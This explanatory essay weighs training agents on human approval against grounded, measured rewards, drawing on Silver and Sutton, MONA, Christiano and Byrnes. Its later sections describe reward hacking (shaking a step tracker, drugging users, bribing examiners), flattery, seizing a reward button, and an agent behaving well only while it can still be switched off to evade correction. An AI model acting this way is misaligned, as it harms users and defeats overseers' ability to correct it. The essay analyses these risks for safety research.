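# Limiting AI agents to strategies human raters can recognise: the case for and against

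## Human judgement and measured results as sources of reward

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a score called a reward, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of AI agents (systems that take a series of actions towards a goal, such as repairing a program or coaching a student) have two main sources of reward: the judgement of people who look at what the agent did, and measurements of what happened afterwards. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argued that human judgement limits what agents can achieve and that measured results should replace it as the main source of reward. The opposite view is that this limit is worth keeping because it also leaves harmful strategies unrewarded when nobody can tell that they are harmful.

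### How reinforcement learning works

Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, described reinforcement learning as learning by trial and error "solely from rewards or punishments". The agent acts on an environment, such as a chessboard, a web browser or a conversation with a user. At each step it observes the state of the environment, takes an action, and may receive a reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent's neural network so that actions that led to high reward become more probable in similar situations. Over many attempts the agent comes to favour some strategies over others, where a strategy is a course of action of one or more steps.

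Reward often arrives late. A chess player may give up a pawn now and win twenty moves later because of it, so the algorithm has to credit the early move with some of the later success. The standard way to do this is to train the agent to maximise a weighted sum of future rewards:

r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the present step, r₂ is the reward for the next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer picks. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts. If γ is 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away still counts for about 37 per cent of its full value. The optimisation horizon is the number of future steps whose reward the training process credits to a present action. A long horizon allows an agent to learn plans whose early steps look pointless or even counterproductive.

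Training strengthens a strategy only if the agent happens to try it and it then earns more reward than the alternatives. The argument about the ceiling concerns the second condition.

### Training on human preferences

Developers turned to people to judge tasks such as summarising a text faithfully or giving sound medical advice, where nothing determines success as clearly as the rules of chess determine who has won. The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for which Silver and Sutton cite a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues and a 2022 paper by Long Ouyang and colleagues.

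The agent starts as a language model trained on a huge amount of human text. It produces two or more answers to the same request, and a human rater (a person whose judgement will become training reward) picks the best one. This rater and others repeat the process for many requests.

These choices then serve as training data for a reward model, a second neural network whose job is to predict how raters would score new behaviour. It assigns each answer a number r, and developers fit it so that the difference between two numbers matches how often raters prefer one answer to the other. The common formula is

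P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If raters choose A over B seven times in ten, A's best-fit score is about 0.85 higher than B's. If they split evenly, both answers get the same score.

Finally, the agent trains against the reward model. It writes new answers, the reward model scores each one, and the reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original language model. Raters never see most of these answers. The reward model scores them instead because people are slow and expensive, and training needs far more scores than they could supply.

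In this procedure, the rater reads the medical advice and judges it without finding out how it affects any patient. Reward computed from raters' judgements of how good an action looks is called preference-based reward.

### Silver and Sutton's ceiling

Silver and Sutton use the term "human prejudgement" for cases where an expert decides whether an agent's action is good, or picks the best of several, without seeing the consequences. They object that the resulting reward is not directly connected to the outcome, so the agent cannot find better strategies that the rater underrates.

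Suppose a tutoring agent can teach Spanish verbs either by explaining the rules clearly or by quizzing students on forms they have not yet met and correcting their mistakes. The quizzed students do better in the exam, but raters who read transcripts of the lessons find the quizzing muddled and prefer the explanations seven times in ten. A reward model trained on these preferences will score explaining about 0.85 above quizzing, and the agent will drift towards explaining. Longer training will strengthen the habit. Hiring more raters with the same taste would not help, because the reward model would reproduce their mistake more exactly. The agent may still try quizzing now and again, so it is a little too strong to say that it "cannot discover" the better strategy. But quizzing gets no extra reward, so training does not keep it.

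The ceiling on the agent's real performance, here the students' exam results, exists because strategies that raters undervalue earn no extra reward. Performance as the raters judge it may still rise.

Silver and Sutton write that reliance on prejudgement "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling", which is more careful than many retellings of their claim. They give no exceptions, but their reasoning implies one. If raters rank strategies in the same order as the results would, they undervalue none of them, and the ceiling does no harm. Later in the paper, Silver and Sutton drop the qualification and make a different, much bolder claim, that RLHF-style training has imposed a ceiling such that "agents cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". The argument about undervalued strategies supports only the more modest claim, because a limit set by what raters appreciate could lie well above what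 anybody already knows. A mathematician, for example, can recognise a good proof without having been able to find it.

Silver and Sutton's evidence comes mostly from games and mathematics. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, found strategies that changed how people play both games. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics, started from around a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million more by working with proof-checking software. Both show how much an agent can do with an exact measure of success. They are weaker evidence that human raters would have held the same systems back, because neither case is a comparison in which only the source of reward changes. Silver and Sutton say that AlphaProof outdid "human-centric approaches", but those systems also differed from it in other ways.

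They also argue from the history of science. An agent that learned from the experts of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one that learned from the experts of 300 years ago would have used Newtonian mechanics. People got past each of these ways of thinking by running experiments and looking at the results. An agent rewarded only for agreeing with the experts of its day cannot correct their errors this way, and a larger panel of experts would not average the errors out, because they are not random.

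### What counts as a grounded reward

Silver and Sutton instead propose grounded reward, which is computed from measured consequences in the environment. Their paper contrasts the two sources task by task, roughly as follows.

| Task | Human prejudgement | Grounded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Health advice | An expert judges the advice | The user's resting heart rate, sleep duration and activity levels |
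| Language teaching | An expert judges the teaching | The student's exam results |
| Reducing global warming | An expert judges a suggested experiment | Observed carbon dioxide levels |
| Baking | An expert judges the recipe | The eater's report of whether the cake was tasty |

Silver and Sutton count human reports as grounded so long as they report consequences. Someone who says that the cake was good, that the headache has eased or that the workout was exhausting is part of the agent's environment and is reporting an effect of what the agent did. An expert who reads the recipe and predicts a good cake is prejudging. Silver and Sutton's distinction therefore depends on whether the reward is assigned before or after the consequences, and has little to do with whether a human or an instrument supplies it.

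This makes some familiar signals hard to classify. Silver and Sutton include "likes" in their list of grounded quantities, alongside profit, error rates and energy consumption. A like for a joke reflects a consequence, since the reader has already been amused or not. A like for investment advice that the reader has not yet followed looks much more like prejudgement, even though the user clicks the same button. Agents that talk to people all day will collect a lot of both kinds of feedback, mixed together.

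*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) uses the idea more narrowly. It describes the era of experience as defined by "verifiable rewards", meaning rewards that an environment can check automatically, such as those from a proof checker. Silver and Sutton would also accept a headache as a source of reward, although it can't be checked this way.

They also expect "no shortage of grounded signals" once agents have rich access to the world. They are probably right, but a signal does not by itself establish whether the agent did what the user wanted. *Echo* (2026), a paper on learning from agents' interactions with their users, starts from the observation that in an open-ended setting such as a digital workspace, no automatic mechanism determines whether an agent's change meets the true objective. Software can record every detail of a change to a document without establishing whether the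 document is now the one the user needed. Similarly, a lower resting heart rate is easy to measure, but the measurement does not settle whether this particular person is in better health.

### The two-level proposal

Silver and Sutton acknowledge a version of this problem. They concede that an agent that maximises one fixed signal does not look like a general-purpose assistant that users can steer towards whatever they want. They sketch one possible answer, in which users can adjust the reward function.

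The reward function in their sketch is a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a single number. When a user asks for help with fitness, the network might combine heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. When the user asks to learn Spanish, it might return exam results. The agent learns by trial and error to raise that number. The user occasionally reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback changes how the network selects and weighs the signals.

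Silver and Sutton describe this in words, as optimisation on two levels. To write it in symbols, let θ stand for the settings of the reward function.

- Lower level: for a given θ, the agent finds the behaviour π(θ) that collects the most reward from the measured signals.
- Upper level: the system adjusts θ so that users give the best possible feedback on the results of π(θ).

Suppose the fitness agent begins with a heavy weight on steps and learns to send its user on long walks late at night. The step count goes up, but the user sleeps badly and complains, so the reward function shifts some weight from steps to sleep and the agent has to look for a different strategy. Most of the learning happens on the lower level without human help, which is why Silver and Sutton expect a small amount of human data to support a large amount of autonomous learning. They also consider it a safety benefit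 that a bad reward function can be corrected in this way.

People still have a role under this proposal, but it differs from their role in RLHF. The user only has to notice how they feel some weeks later, not judge whether a piece of advice is sensible. A strategy that no doctor could understand would earn full reward if the measurements improved and the user stayed content. For Silver and Sutton, this is the proposal's whole appeal, because it would let an agent go beyond the strategies that human raters can recognise.

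### The case for leaving the ceiling in place

Both men have since started companies around the idea of learning from experience. Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company is valued at $5 billion and aims to reach superintelligence by the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs. Sutton co-founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Its goal, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, is to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Both men have in mind systems that go well beyond a language model with some reinforcement learning added at the end. *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment*, a critique on the AI Alignment Forum, interprets these systems as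 agents whose behaviour comes almost entirely from reinforcement learning. If that is right, the choice of reward matters even more for them than for present agents, because little else would shape what they do.

Supporters of limiting agents to recognisable strategies accept the mechanism that Silver and Sutton describe, but argue that it is also a safeguard. Raters who cannot see the merit of a strategy withhold reward from it whether it is brilliant or harmful, so an agent that depends on their approval has no incentive to learn harmful strategies that nobody could recognise as harmful. Grounded reward removes this filter and reinforces whatever raises the measured result, however it does so. The case for keeping the filter depends on whether the protection is real, and whether it justifies the loss of performance when rival developers are free to do without it.

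## What it means for a rater to recognise a good strategy

How far an agent can outdo its raters depends on what they must be able to do before a strategy earns reward. With preference-based reward, a rater who sees the strategy has to judge that it is good before anyone knows how it turns out. This is less restrictive than requiring raters to think of the strategy themselves, in which case an agent could never outdo them. It is more restrictive than requiring them only to appreciate a strategy after it has succeeded, which would rule out hardly any good strategies.

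### Five abilities that are easy to confuse

*Cognitive uncontainability* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2015) discusses agents whose options people cannot foresee. It gives the example of people in the 11th century who want to cool their house. They would understand a proposal to bring in cool water from the river and run it over nearby surfaces. A sketch of an air conditioner would mean nothing to them unless somebody ran the machine or explained it, because they don't know the physics that makes it work.

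| Ability | River water | Air conditioner |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the strategy | Yes | No |
| Recognising its merit in advance | Yes | No, not from the sketch |
| Recognising its merit in hindsight | Yes | Yes, after a hot afternoon with the machine running |
| Explaining why it works | Roughly | No |
| Checking the result | Yes | Partly: they can feel the cool air but cannot test the coolant for poison |

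Of the ways to recognise a good strategy, hindsight and checking are the most alike. In hindsight, a rater judges the strategy, while in checking, the rater confirms that the result is correct or safe. A gambler who stakes his savings on one number and wins can confirm the result by counting the money, but the strategy was still foolish. Conversely, the household can be delighted with the air conditioner all summer and have no way to find out that the coolant leaks.

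Explaining is also a separate ability, since an experienced teacher can often tell that a lesson plan will fail without being able to say why. Checking requires none of the other four. For example, anyone with a calculator can confirm that two numbers multiply to a third, regardless of how someone found them.

Preference-based reward relies only on the rater's ability to recognise a good strategy in advance, so that ability limits which strategies an agent can learn from it. The rater doesn't need to be able to produce the better answer herself or explain why it works.

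*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on a training method that deliberately limits agents to strategies raters can recognise, uses the image of a spotlight on the strategies that human experts can understand. "Understand" is slightly too strong, because the method rewards a strategy based on the rater's prediction that it will work, and she may make that prediction by feel. The paper is more exact elsewhere, where it says the agent learns only plans that "humans predict to be good".

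Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction. He calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds. A strong chess program is uncontainable on the board for a novice, who can't imagine every move it might play. An agent is strongly uncontainable if it also knows facts that people don't, and can use them to form strategies that people would not recognise in advance as successful. The ceiling still allows an agent to be uncontainable in the first sense, since raters can reward a move that would never have occurred to them. But it removes the reward for strategies that raters would not recognise in advance as successful.

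### Why the ceiling lies above human performance

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) is the classic demonstration that people can recognise the behaviour they want even when they can't perform it themselves. One agent controlled Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. It is hard for a person to show such a body how to do a backflip, and the researchers saw no clear way to write a formula that would reward one. Instead, they watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do a backflip, land upright and repeat it.

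This example clearly separates recognising a good strategy from producing one. It is weaker evidence about whether raters can recognise a good strategy in advance, because the raters (here, the researchers themselves) watched the flip as it happened and did not have to predict anything that came later.

Christiano and colleagues' experiments with Atari video games come closer to testing foresight. In Enduro, a racing game, an agent that learns from the score has to overtake by chance before it can learn to do so. Human raters tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, and the agent trained on their choices outperformed a standard algorithm trained on the real score. In Q*bert, a puzzle game, the agent trained on human choices did not learn to beat even the first level. The researchers suspected that short clips of the game were too confusing to judge. Training an agent on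 what raters recognise in advance can evidently work better than training it on the score, or hardly work at all, depending on how much of a strategy's merit is visible in what the raters see.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a general result about how far this kind of judgement can carry an agent. Let V(s) be how well an expert would do from situation s if she carried on alone. At each step the agent receives the immediate reward for its action plus the expected V of the situation that follows, and it picks the action with the highest total. The expert's own choice is always among the options, so by this measure the agent's choice is never worse than hers. The theorem is that the advantage carries over to the task as a whole:

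V_agent(s) ≥ V_expert(s) for every situation s

Suppose a chess master's preferred move in some position would give her a 55 per cent chance of winning. The agent proposes a move she had not considered, and she correctly judges that it would raise her chance to 60 per cent. The agent plays it, and the same can happen on the next turn. An agent guided entirely by her judgement could therefore beat her over a whole game.

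The proof assumes that the expert's estimates are exact and that the agent optimises perfectly, so it shows what is possible but guarantees nothing about real raters. In practice, how well the agent can perform depends on whether plans are easier to evaluate than to generate and execute, a rougher claim that Farquhar and colleagues also make. That seems right for most tasks, but programmers often find it quicker to write code than to check that somebody else's is correct.

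### The ceiling in numbers

To define the ceiling formally, give each strategy s three numbers:

- H(s) is the rater's estimate of the strategy's value, made in advance.
- G(s) is the measured outcome, which is what a grounded reward would pay.
- Q(s) is the true value, including harms that nobody measures.

For simplicity, ignore the reward model and suppose that the agent tries every strategy and that training settles on the one with the highest score. Training on approval then selects the strategy with the highest H. Call it s_H. The loss is the best true value available minus the true value of the strategy selected:

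loss = max Q(s) − Q(s_H)

For training on measured outcomes, s_G, the strategy with the highest G, takes the place of s_H. The five invented strategies below show how the two differ.

| Strategy | H (rater's estimate) | G (measured outcome) | Q (true value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: familiar | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B: new but recognisable | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| C: good but unrecognised | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| D: looks good but is poor | 9 | 2 | 2 |
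| E: harmful but scores well | 1 | 12 | −50 |

The best strategy is C, with a true value of 10. Selecting by approval gives D, which is worth 2, so the loss is 8. Selecting by measured outcome gives E, and the loss is 60. Without D, selecting by approval would give B and a loss of only 2. Without E, selecting by measured outcome would give C and no loss.

Approval's loss of 8 therefore has two causes. Raters cannot see that C is better than B, which accounts for 2 points, and they mistake D for something better than B, which accounts for the other 6. The first loss is due to the ceiling, which in this example is 8, the value of the best strategy whose merit the raters can see. That is still higher than the value of A, the only strategy available to an agent limited to familiar human practice.

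Raters can underrate a strategy without excluding it, as long as they still score it above the alternatives. If they had given C a score of 8.5, well short of its true value, it would still have ranked above B.

Training on approval excludes both C and E, since neither looks like a good idea to the rater. A rater who thought E merely pointless would also give it a 1, so the score doesn't show that anyone noticed the harm. Training on measured outcomes allows both strategies and favours E, because 12 is more than 10.

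With these numbers, no weighted average of the two signals, H and G, selects C either. An equal mix selects B, which is a better strategy than either signal selects alone, but only because E's measured score is so low. If E scored 20 instead of 12, the equal mix would select E.

The ceiling gives no protection against D, which earns the highest approval. The mechanism also doesn't prevent such a strategy from being much worse than mediocre. It could look excellent and have a true value of −50. Christiano and colleagues met a harmless version of this problem. The standard versions of their robot tasks penalise large torques, the turning forces at the joints, but a person watching a video can't see torque, so they removed the penalty. This did no harm in a simulator, but on a real machine, a gait that looked smooth and wore out the joints would be a strategy like D. Preference training of language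 models does produce such strategies, and flattery is a familiar example.

Which loss is smaller depends on how likely training is to find E. If it finds E with probability p and otherwise settles on C, the expected loss from using measured outcomes is 60p. Without D, the loss from using approval is 2, so approval is the better choice once p exceeds about 3 per cent. With D, the loss from approval is 8, and p has to exceed about 13 per cent. The figures are arbitrary, but they show why D matters so much to the case for the ceiling. The more often raters are fooled, the more likely the hidden harm has to be before approval is worth using.

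### Move 37

The best-known real candidate for a strategy like C is a move in a game of Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, and won four. Its 37th move in the second game placed a stone in a largely open area on the right of the board, away from a group of stones that AlphaGo seemed to be abandoning. One of the English-language commentators thought the move was a mistake. Lee left the room and spent nearly 15 minutes on his reply after he returned. AlphaGo won the game.

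Google announced after the match that, on its data, a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing the move. An expert could easily approve of a move that experts almost never play, so this figure doesn't show that the move was beyond human comprehension, though people often cite it that way. Google gave the same odds for a move that a human did play, Lee's 78th in the fourth game, which won him that game.

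The evidence is mixed on whether experts could recognise AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol as a good one. The commentators could not evaluate it when it appeared, and a player quoted by Google Arts & Culture said it went against all conventional teaching. Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost to AlphaGo the previous October and then advised its developers. He also found the move odd at first, but said that after about ten seconds he saw how it worked with the black stones already on the board.

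If Fan Hui remembered this correctly, Move 37 was recognisable in advance, at least to him. That conclusion is uncertain because he gave his account after AlphaGo had won, had spent five months playing against the program, and knew which player had made the move. He also called the move beautiful, not better than every conventional alternative, and a rater would have had to rank it first for training to select it.

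Farquhar and colleagues are more definite, writing that a human overseer could not have predicted how advantageous the move was, and that the move would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with their method. The first claim is probably right for most raters, including most professionals, but Fan Hui's account shows that it is too strong to apply to everyone.

One rater can therefore recognise a good strategy that another cannot. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, uses the difficulty of judging AlphaGo's Move 37 to motivate amplified oversight, which means helping raters judge more than they could unaided. The stated goal is for the rater to judge as well as she would if she understood all of the system's reasons and could reflect without limit. Such a rater would easily recognise Move 37 as a good move.

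### Merit that people see only afterwards

Lee came to admire the move. Google DeepMind quotes him as saying that he had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine calculating probabilities, but that this move convinced him it was creative. Farquhar and colleagues likewise write that the move baffled top players and that people understood it to be brilliant once the game was over.

A strategy falls under the ceiling only if raters can see its merit before they know the results. A rater who waits for the results will tend to give high marks to whatever produced good ones. Her H then becomes a copy of G, and E comes in along with C.

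This would do no harm in Go, where winning is all that anyone wants from a move, so G equals Q for every strategy and nothing like E can exist. Farquhar and colleagues point out that Move 37 was very good because the reward in Go is perfectly specified. Where the reward may be wrong, a baffling strategy with a high score might be a good one that humans never discovered or a bad one that was scored wrongly, and people can't be relied on to tell which. Bafflement isn't a sign of quality either. Yudkowsky notes that a system can be less competent than humans and still be unpredictable, simply because it searches where they have difficulty searching. Move 37 is a good example of the strategies the ceiling can exclude, but it can't illustrate what the ceiling protects against, because the score in Go is never wrong.

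Explaining a strategy to a rater beforehand is different from letting the rater judge it in hindsight. Yudkowsky's 11th-century household fails to recognise the air conditioner partly because nobody has told it how the machine works. If somebody taught it the relevant physics, it could recognise from the sketch that the design was good before the machine had run. Farquhar and colleagues allow an agent trained by their method to argue for its action before the rater scores it, but they warn that this can also make the agent more likely to learn to win approval for a bad action. In the invented example, a good explanation might raise C's score from 3 to 9, and a persuasive false one could do the same for another action like D.

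Raters can still learn to recognise a strategy after the fact, and later agents could then use it. Professionals who have studied Move 37, for example, may recognise a similar move. But they had that move to study only because AlphaGo was allowed to learn from who won.

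## The argument for keeping the ceiling, premise by premise

Paul Christiano proposed deliberately limiting agents by human judgement in *Approval directed agents* (2014), more than ten years before Silver and Sutton objected to that limit. Christiano, later the first author of the paper about the backflipping robot, wanted an alternative to agents that pursue outcomes. He was writing about how an agent should choose its actions, whereas Silver and Sutton write about what should earn reward in training, but his reasons are still central to the case for the ceiling.

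### Approval-directed agents

Christiano imagines an overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Before each action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each option after thinking about it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. Hugh rarely has to rate anything, because Arthur works from predictions. Christiano calls this approval-directed behaviour, in contrast to a goal-directed agent, which picks whatever will lead to the best outcome. In chess, an approval-directed Arthur chooses moves by whether Hugh would think they are good, rather than by whether they lead to a win.

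Christiano acknowledges that the lesser of Arthur's and Hugh's abilities limits how good Arthur's decisions can be, because Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both of them. But the ability that matters in Hugh is his ability to judge, and Christiano gives several reasons why this could go well beyond what Hugh manages in daily life. The imagined Hugh can spend hours on a choice that the real Hugh would have to make in a second. He can use computers and assistants, and he can judge the small steps of a calculation as well as the final move. Christiano also allows him hindsight, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument, because an agent that predicted ratings made with hindsight would still be pursuing outcomes.

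Part of the safety comes from how little Hugh has to know. To rate an action, he only has to know what the agent knows, whereas rating outcomes would require him to judge whole futures, including parts that nobody alive could understand. *Abstract approval-direction*, a follow-up that Christiano wrote about a year later, gives the example of an agent choosing between two closed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. If the overseer works out which box is more likely to contain the diamond given the agent's evidence, his rating gives the agent all the guidance it can use, even if he never finds out where the diamond is.

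Christiano also expected mistakes to be milder. If Hugh rates carelessly, Arthur becomes careless too, and Hugh soon notices. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, however, has a reason to hide the problem, because Hugh would fix it. By the same reasoning, an agent guided by approval switches off when it predicts that its user would prefer that, even if it is convinced that it could serve the user better by staying on.

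These arguments rely on imagined cases, and they are more convincing if Hugh is careless than if the agent systematically fools him. Christiano warns in his follow-up that an agent trained on people's ratings might choose actions that distort a rater's judgement when she merely looks at them, and he notes that some safety researchers consider this fatal to the idea.

### The argument

Applied to training, the case for the ceiling has four premises:

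1. Capable agents will find strategies that people cannot evaluate.
2. Measured rewards are imperfect, and strong optimisation favours strategies where the measurement and the true value part.
3. Training strengthens only what earns reward, so an agent trained on approval does not learn strategies that earn no approval.
4. The harm from a bad unrecognised strategy can exceed the gain from a good one, and may be irreversible.

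The conclusion is that developers should reward only strategies that raters recognise as good, and accept losing the good ones that raters miss.

### Will agents find strategies that people cannot evaluate?

Silver and Sutton are counting on this premise being true. They expect agents to discover ways of thinking that are more efficient than human language, and they concede that this may make future systems harder to interpret. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, an Alignment Forum critique of their paper, points out that Farquhar and colleagues describe the same kind of strategy in strikingly similar language, but as something to avoid. Byrnes thinks both groups have a point, because creative long-term plans that people don't understand make an agent both more capable and more dangerous.

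A sceptic can reply that people don't need to evaluate the strategy if they can evaluate the result. In the discussion below his essay, Byrnes himself observes that people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how umbrellas are made. He imagines a user who asks an agent to earn a billion dollars and presses a reward button only when sure the money has arrived. Byrnes expects this to work until the agent can seize the button.

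Judging an agent by its results seems to be enough for a lot of commercial work, but only where the results show everything people care about. The owner of an umbrella can tell that it keeps him dry, but not what the factory put in the river. Some results are also as hard to judge as the strategies behind them. Byrnes's example is research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Experts in that field have disagreed for years, so wrong arguments must be convincing some of them, and an agent rewarded for convincing its user would have no particular reason to be correct.

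Another objection to the premise is that raters could be improved. If AI assistants could explain to them everything an agent knows, raters could recognise all of its strategies. The ceiling would then exclude nothing, so it would neither reduce performance nor provide protection. Christiano's follow-up calls it an open question whether assistants can do this. As long as they can't, the gap between what the agent knows and what raters know causes both the danger and the lost performance.

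### Does optimisation favour misleading measurements?

The second premise is less obvious than it looks. Write the measured outcome of a strategy as its true value plus an error:

G = Q + e

An agent that searches for the highest G selects partly for high Q and partly for high e. If Q and e are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, then on average half of any measured advantage is real. A harder search still finds better strategies, but the improvement is smaller than the measurements suggest. Imperfect measurement becomes a problem only when extreme errors are more common than extreme true values, because the very highest scores are then nearly all error. The problem becomes serious when whatever inflates the measurement also does damage.

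Byrnes shows how this could happen with Silver and Sutton's own examples. If the fitness assistant earns reward for steps on a wearable tracker, it could take the tracker from the user and attach it to a paint shaker. A strong optimiser would prefer this because the tracker would record more steps than it would under any real exercise plan. If the assistant earns reward for sleep, it could drug the user. An agent that has five years to raise a Spanish exam result could bribe the examiner, or steal money now in case it is useful for tuition later.

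Byrnes has in mind agents far more capable than present ones, but simple agents already do similar things in simulation. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, work with four such cases:

- Self-driving cars that earn reward for the average speed on a highway block the on-ramp so that other vehicles can't join.
- An agent sets lockdown rules in a pandemic, and its reward leaves out their political cost. It keeps severe restrictions in place even when few people are infected.
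- An insulin controller with a reward that puts too much weight on saving money sacrifices the patient's health.
- A gardening agent finds a square from which all the tomatoes look watered, and stops watering them.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect such gaps. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Skalse and colleagues about pairs of reward functions. A pair is hackable if some change in the agent's behaviour raises one reward and lowers the other. If the agent may follow any policy, including any random mixture of actions, every pair is hackable unless both rewards rank all policies the same way or one of them is constant, and a constant reward is useless for training. Random mixtures matter because they let the agent adjust its behaviour slightly in any direction, and two non-constant rewards that rank policies differently will disagree about some direction. There are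 exceptions if the agent can choose only from a restricted set of policies.

This result proves that a bad trade exists, but not that training will find it. It also applies to raters' approval, which, like a step count, is an imperfect stand-in for true value. On its own, the second premise is a reason to distrust every reward. It supports using approval only if approval goes wrong less dangerously than other rewards. This is plausible for strategies that nobody understands, because a step counter counts any shaking as steps, whereas a rater gives no credit for a plan whose point she can't see.

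### Can people correct a measured reward in time?

Silver and Sutton grant that learning from experience increases some safety risks, because agents that act on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene. But they also think learning from experience has safety benefits, and if they are right, an imperfect measurement need not lead to disaster.

One of these benefits is that an experienced agent can adapt. It could work around broken hardware, adjust to a pandemic, or notice that its behaviour is causing people concern or distress and change course. Byrnes answers that noticing distress is not the same as caring about it. Hunters pay close attention to what an animal sees and wants, but they still shoot it. If the agent is rewarded when people show fewer signs of distress, it has an incentive to reduce those signs, which it could do by forcing people to look happy. Silver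 and Sutton's claim holds if the agent can reduce the signs only by behaving better, and it weakens as the agent gains other ways to reduce them.

They also argue that people can correct a bad reward function step by step. If an agent were making too many paperclips, signs of human concern would lead to a change in its reward long before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people set each other targets and revise them when they see somebody gaming the system. They claim only that this can "often" work, with no guarantee of perfect alignment.

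Byrnes agrees that this works today. In what he calls the usual agent debugging loop, developers train an agent, watch what it does, and if it does the wrong thing, switch it off, change the reward and try again. For instance, when an agent in a boat-racing game racked up points by spinning in circles, a designer could respond by adding waypoints along the course. Byrnes expects the loop to keep producing impressive and profitable agents for quite a while, then fail abruptly. Once an agent was good enough at planning to foresee the correction, it would plan around it by behaving well while its developers could still switch it off, much as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed brings a packed lunch.

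Byrnes doesn't think the two-level proposal helps. He interprets it as a system that tunes the weights on, say, a hundred measured signals in response to a user's feedback, though he says he may have misunderstood the sketch. If every possible setting gives a capable agent a reason to do something terrible, it doesn't matter how well the system chooses among them. Byrnes supports the claim about every setting with examples and a challenge to write down a reward function he can't break, but he doesn't prove it. Still, Silver and Sutton haven't written down such a function, even though they are the ones proposing to train agents this way.

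Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues offer some experimental evidence on step-by-step correction. Their method starts from a flawed reward that a person has written and adds a learned correction to it:

repaired reward = written reward + correction

In each round, an agent trains on the current reward. The method then collects preferences between this agent's runs and those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. It fits the correction to these preferences while trying to leave the written reward unchanged wherever the agent and the reference policy agree. Where they disagree, it tends to lower the reward for the worse run instead of raising it for the better one, on the theory that most reward hacking comes from rewards that are too high in some situations.

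The researchers tested this method on the highway, pandemic, insulin and tomato tasks, with three training runs for each. After two corrections, it did much better than every alternative on all the tasks except the highway, where it tied with one that learned a reward from preferences alone. By the end, it matched or beat all the alternatives on every task, and its agents outperformed the reference policies. A fairly small number of preferences can apparently fix a badly flawed reward.

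However, no people took part. The researchers generated the preferences from each simulation's true reward, with some random noise, so their artificial judge could detect every harm that counted. The judge also compared complete runs, so it had hindsight. These results support Silver and Sutton for harms the judge can see and for agents that don't resist correction. Byrnes is worried about the opposite case. Even in these simulations, the repair did not always last. In the insulin task, an agent's performance eventually got worse when it trained on the repaired reward for longer than the researchers had allowed for during the repairs.

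One commenter on Byrnes's essay argued more hopefully that developers might have to solve reward hacking before they could build extremely capable agents. Otherwise, the agents would write papers that look good but are wrong and programs that pass their tests but don't work. Byrnes replied that developers can simply wait to give the reward until they are sure the paper is correct or the program works. This would fix the failures that hurt the product, but not the ones that nobody discovers.

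Silver and Sutton's last point is that the slow pace of the physical world may act as a natural brake on AI self-improvement. Even a drug that AI helped to design has to go through lengthy trials. This is probably true of drugs, but much less so of software or mathematics. AlphaProof, for example, learned mathematics without any physical experiments. Silver and Sutton also want agents to plan with world models, which are learned simulations that predict the consequences of an action, and these would reduce the need for real trials. Slow feedback also delays corrections, not just progress. If bad health advice takes ten years to show its effects, the agent may have given it to many people by then.

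### Is an unrewarded strategy never learned?

The third premise supplies the mechanism for the whole argument, but it is too strong as stated. An agent can acquire aims that its reward did not specify, even if the reward is correct. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines it as a failure in which an agent in unfamiliar circumstances keeps its capabilities but pursues the wrong goal.

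*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a standard example from a video game. The agent earns reward if and only if it collects a coin, so nothing is wrong with the reward. But during training the coin is almost always at the end of the level, and the agent learns to go to the end. As long as the coin stays there, nobody can tell whether the agent is aiming for the coin or for the end of the level. When the coin is somewhere else, the agent skilfully makes its way to the end without collecting it.

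*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a more striking case. An agent that has to visit spheres in the right order learns to do so by following an expert. The agent follows just as closely when its partner is an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in the wrong order. It keeps following even while it receives negative rewards, although it can observe its past rewards.

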